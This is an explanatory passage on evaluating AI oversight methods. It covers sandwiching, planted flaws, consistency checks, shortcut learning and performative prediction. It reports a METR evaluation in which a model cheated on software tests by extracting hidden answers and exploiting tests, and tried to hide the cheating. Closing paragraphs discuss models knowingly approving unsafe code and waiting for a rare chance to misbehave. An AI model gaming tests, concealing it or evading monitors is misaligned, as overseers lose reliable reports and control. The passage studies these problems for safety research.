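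*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that it is hard to verify whether an oversight method works, because people by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks that need it. The survey also raises the question of how an overseer should respond when a system trained this way seems to be misbehaving. The overseer may have caught a real failure or misunderstood a correct answer. Always deferring to the system would mean not overseeing it, but always overruling it would limit it to the overseer's own judgment.

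Researchers can sometimes find the answer by running a piece of code or performing an experiment and seeing what happens, as Leike describes in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This works for many programs, but he wouldn't want to let an AI agent act just to find out whether its actions harm someone.

### Asking the experts afterwards

Sandwiching gets better labels by having experts check what non-experts supervised. In Bowman and colleagues' full design, researchers use what the experts find to improve the oversight method, then repeat the process. The aim is a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt without expert feedback.

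Their own experiment was simpler. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot and a different 100 without it. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU dataset, while the other had five minutes per question to answer QuALITY questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The researchers used the datasets' answer keys instead of hiring experts.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, with a time limit |
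|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people's weighted vote, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% (no time limit) |

Even with the model's help, participants couldn't reliably tell which of their answers were right. On MMLU, the group vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. If that confidence had been justified, we would have expected about one wrong answer.

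Participants also saw the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this removes one of the main difficulties of oversight, which is knowing when a method is reliable enough to use. They also excluded one of the five participants in each group because these two did much better than the others without help and outperformed the model. Excluding them kept the model more capable than the participants, as the design requires, but made it harder to observe cases where the model's help was useless.

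The experiment leaves both readings open because nobody trained a student on the participants' answers. Researchers could extend it by training students of several sizes on those answers and counting the mistakes each student copies.

If researchers try 20 oversight methods and keep the one that experts rate highest, its score will probably be too high, because they selected it for that score. A fair test would use new tasks. Even then, sandwiching works only while better judges exist, and Leike expects that developers will eventually have nobody left to pay for better labels.

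### Planting a flaw

When no better judge is available, developers can test a supervisor by making a piece of work worse on purpose. They might take a patch of unknown quality, remove a security check, and ask the supervisor which version is better. They can be fairly sure the altered version is worse without knowing whether the original was safe. Leike calls these alterations "tampers".

Planted flaws can also help estimate how many natural flaws a reviewer misses. Suppose developers plant 50 flaws, and he catches 45 of them and 18 natural ones. If natural flaws are equally easy to find, he has caught 90% of them, so there were about 20 and he missed about two. If natural flaws are harder to find and he catches only 30% of them, there were about 60 and he missed about 42. The test gives the same result in both cases, so the estimate depends on how closely the planted flaws resemble the natural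 ones. Leike says making planted flaws realistic is quite difficult.

His former team at OpenAI ran into this problem when it trained models to criticise code. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and recorded the changes, and the team used these examples to train and test the critics. The trained critics missed fewer bugs, but the test bugs came from the same source as the training bugs. The team also tested whether a critic helped people tell working programs from faulty ones that a model had written. People did slightly better with a critic on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

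A more basic limit is that people can only plant flaws they can think of. The reviewer who has never heard of the database flaw won't plant it, and neither will anyone else at the company if they haven't heard of it either. Leike therefore also suggests training models to introduce flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible. This could reveal weaknesses that people hadn't considered, though someone still has to confirm that the altered work is worse.

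Developers can check a model's consistency without a better judge, by asking it the same question in different ways or comparing its answer with its own criticism of that answer. Leike argues that each additional check makes it harder to keep up a lie, so a model that passes enough of them is either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar". But a human simulator could also pass, so passing these checks does less to distinguish the two readings than correct answers on cases that the supervisor got wrong.

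### One model and three scores

An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much can depend on how tasks are marked. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested the model on software tasks before its release to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that exposed information about hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The table shows the estimate under three ways of scoring these attempts. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding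 record* (Buntz, 2026) reports the middle one.

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks measure reliably |

The model's work is the same in every row, but the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. According to Buntz, METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. An evaluator who trusted the automatic scores would have gotten the estimate in the bottom row.

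The top row could also be wrong in either direction. If METR missed some of the cheating, those attempts still count as successes and the estimate is too high. If the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly, counting its cheating as failure makes the estimate too low. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model tried to hide evidence of its cheating, so METR could plausibly have missed some cases. If a later model has a lower rate of detected cheating, it may be cheating less or hiding it better.

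The evaluation doesn't show how the model came to cheat. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often it cheats, and METR didn't compare a copy of the model trained on accurate rewards with one trained on faulty rewards. A model could exploit a weak test under either reading. To get evidence on which reading is right, researchers would have to train both copies and grade their work with a check that neither had learned to fool.

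### Is any of this new?

Machine-learning researchers already study models that learn the wrong rule and predictions that change the data they are about. A sceptic could therefore say the alignment-specific reading only renames old problems.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that work on standard tests but fail in more challenging conditions. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify them by location, so it did well on similar pictures but no better than chance when the shapes moved. In a real case, a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise particular hospitals, partly from a metal token visible on the scans.

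The idea of shortcuts covers much of the problem with noisy feedback. Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as a kind of shortcut, and give the example of an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris so it would never lose. They also note that adding more data rarely removes shortcuts, which is a reason to doubt that remedy even without a theory specific to alignment.

However, the labels in the star and moon example are all correct. Shape and location both fit them, so training could find the intended rule. In their general scheme, too, the intended rule always fits the training data. But the rule "reject unsafe patches" disagrees with 200 of the 1,000 verdicts from the reviewer with the blind spot, so a student that fits his verdicts perfectly can't be using the intended rule.

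Geirhos and colleagues do discuss one case in which the labels were biased. Amazon built a hiring tool that learned from earlier human decisions and came to prefer men. Removing applicants' names didn't help, because the tool could infer gender from clues such as the name of a women's college. But the tests that Geirhos and colleagues recommend have a clearly defined correct solution, which developers lack when nobody can judge the work.

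Geirhos and colleagues also recommend not crediting a system with a sophisticated ability if a shortcut would explain what it does. Rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by distinguishing subtle colours were actually smelling the paint. Similarly, a student that seems to simulate its supervisor when it approves the database flaw may simply have learned that such patches pass, without representing anything about the reviewer.

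Researchers could tell these explanations apart by testing the student on errors it has never seen. Suppose the reviewer also overlooks time zone mistakes, but the training patches contain none. Learning only a shortcut about database commands would not make the student more likely to approve patches with these mistakes. If the student still approves them more often than one trained on correct verdicts, and this holds across many reviewers with different blind spots, it has probably learned something about the reviewers. This would be much stronger evidence for a human simulator than copied errors on familiar patches.

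The other established field, performative prediction, deals with feedback between a model and its data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. If $\theta$ stands for the model's settings and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that result from using that model, its average loss is

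$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The model appears twice in the formula, because it both makes the predictions and changes the cases it has to predict.

Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank predicted a 50% default rate, and each extra percentage point in the prediction raises the default rate by 0.2 points. If the bank predicts 70%, then 74% default. If it retrains and predicts 74%, then 74.8% default. With repeated retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point performatively stable, because retraining it on the resulting data would leave it unchanged. They prove that retraining reaches a stable point under certain conditions on the loss, as long as a small change in the model doesn't change the data too much.

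A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest loss. With a squared-error loss, the bank would minimize its loss by predicting about 83%, which pushes the default rate up to about 77%. The prediction is less accurate on average, but the outcomes are less uncertain, so the total loss is lower. This loss doesn't include the harm to borrowers, who are worse off.

Perdomo and colleagues say reinforcement learning can be seen as a case of performative prediction, since the policy determines what data it encounters. This covers the policy that makes a rare flaw common. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models work well on the data that results from deploying them. The survey also warns against treating performative prediction as merely Goodhart's law under another name.

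But the bank eventually finds out who defaulted, whereas the company in the patch example sees only whether the reviewer approved. Suppose a policy writes only patches with the flaw he never notices, and a reward model predicts that he will approve them all. These predictions are all correct, so retraining on his new verdicts changes nothing. The system is stable by this definition, but every patch is unsafe. Performative prediction explains how a model can change its own data, but the standard theory assumes that the recorded outcomes are the ones that matter.

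### Trying and getting it wrong

Accuracy alone also can't show whether a system is aligned in Paul Christiano's sense, which means that it is trying to do what its operator wants. An aligned system can still misunderstand a request or make a serious mistake, and even a very capable system is still misaligned if it isn't trying to do what the operator wants.

Suppose two students approve the same 200 unsafe patches. One knows nothing about database flaws, so it may be trying to find unsafe code and failing. The other explains the flaw correctly when someone asks how an attacker could break in, but still approves the patch when asked for a verdict. Both students have the same error rate in noisy-label theory. The second may have a different problem under Christiano's definition, because it isn't using what it knows to do what the company wants.

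Bowman and colleagues offer a more practical criterion. They consider a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as training on a moderate amount of good data, makes it perform well. They call a capable model misaligned if it does badly when simply asked to do the task. To apply this test, researchers could give both students 50 correct verdicts on patches with the database flaw. If one quickly learns to reject flawed patches of many unfamiliar forms and the other needs thousands of examples, the first probably already had the knowledge.

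This criterion doesn't show why a model failed to use its knowledge. It would classify both a model that misunderstood the question and one that deliberately gave a wrong answer as misaligned, whereas Christiano would treat the misunderstanding as an error. If rewording the question fixes the problem, the model probably misunderstood it. Misunderstanding is a less plausible explanation if the model gives correct verdicts only when it expects a security test.

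Leike argues that methods for bringing out a model's full ability would also help detect deception. Developers could use one copy of the model to monitor another, and if misconduct is easier to detect than to commit, a monitor using its full ability should catch a model of similar capability. He grants that a model could still behave well on most tasks and wait for a rare opportunity. The argument also depends on how developers train the monitor, because a monitor trained on the same faulty verdicts as the policy may learn to approve the flaws that the policy has learned to produce.
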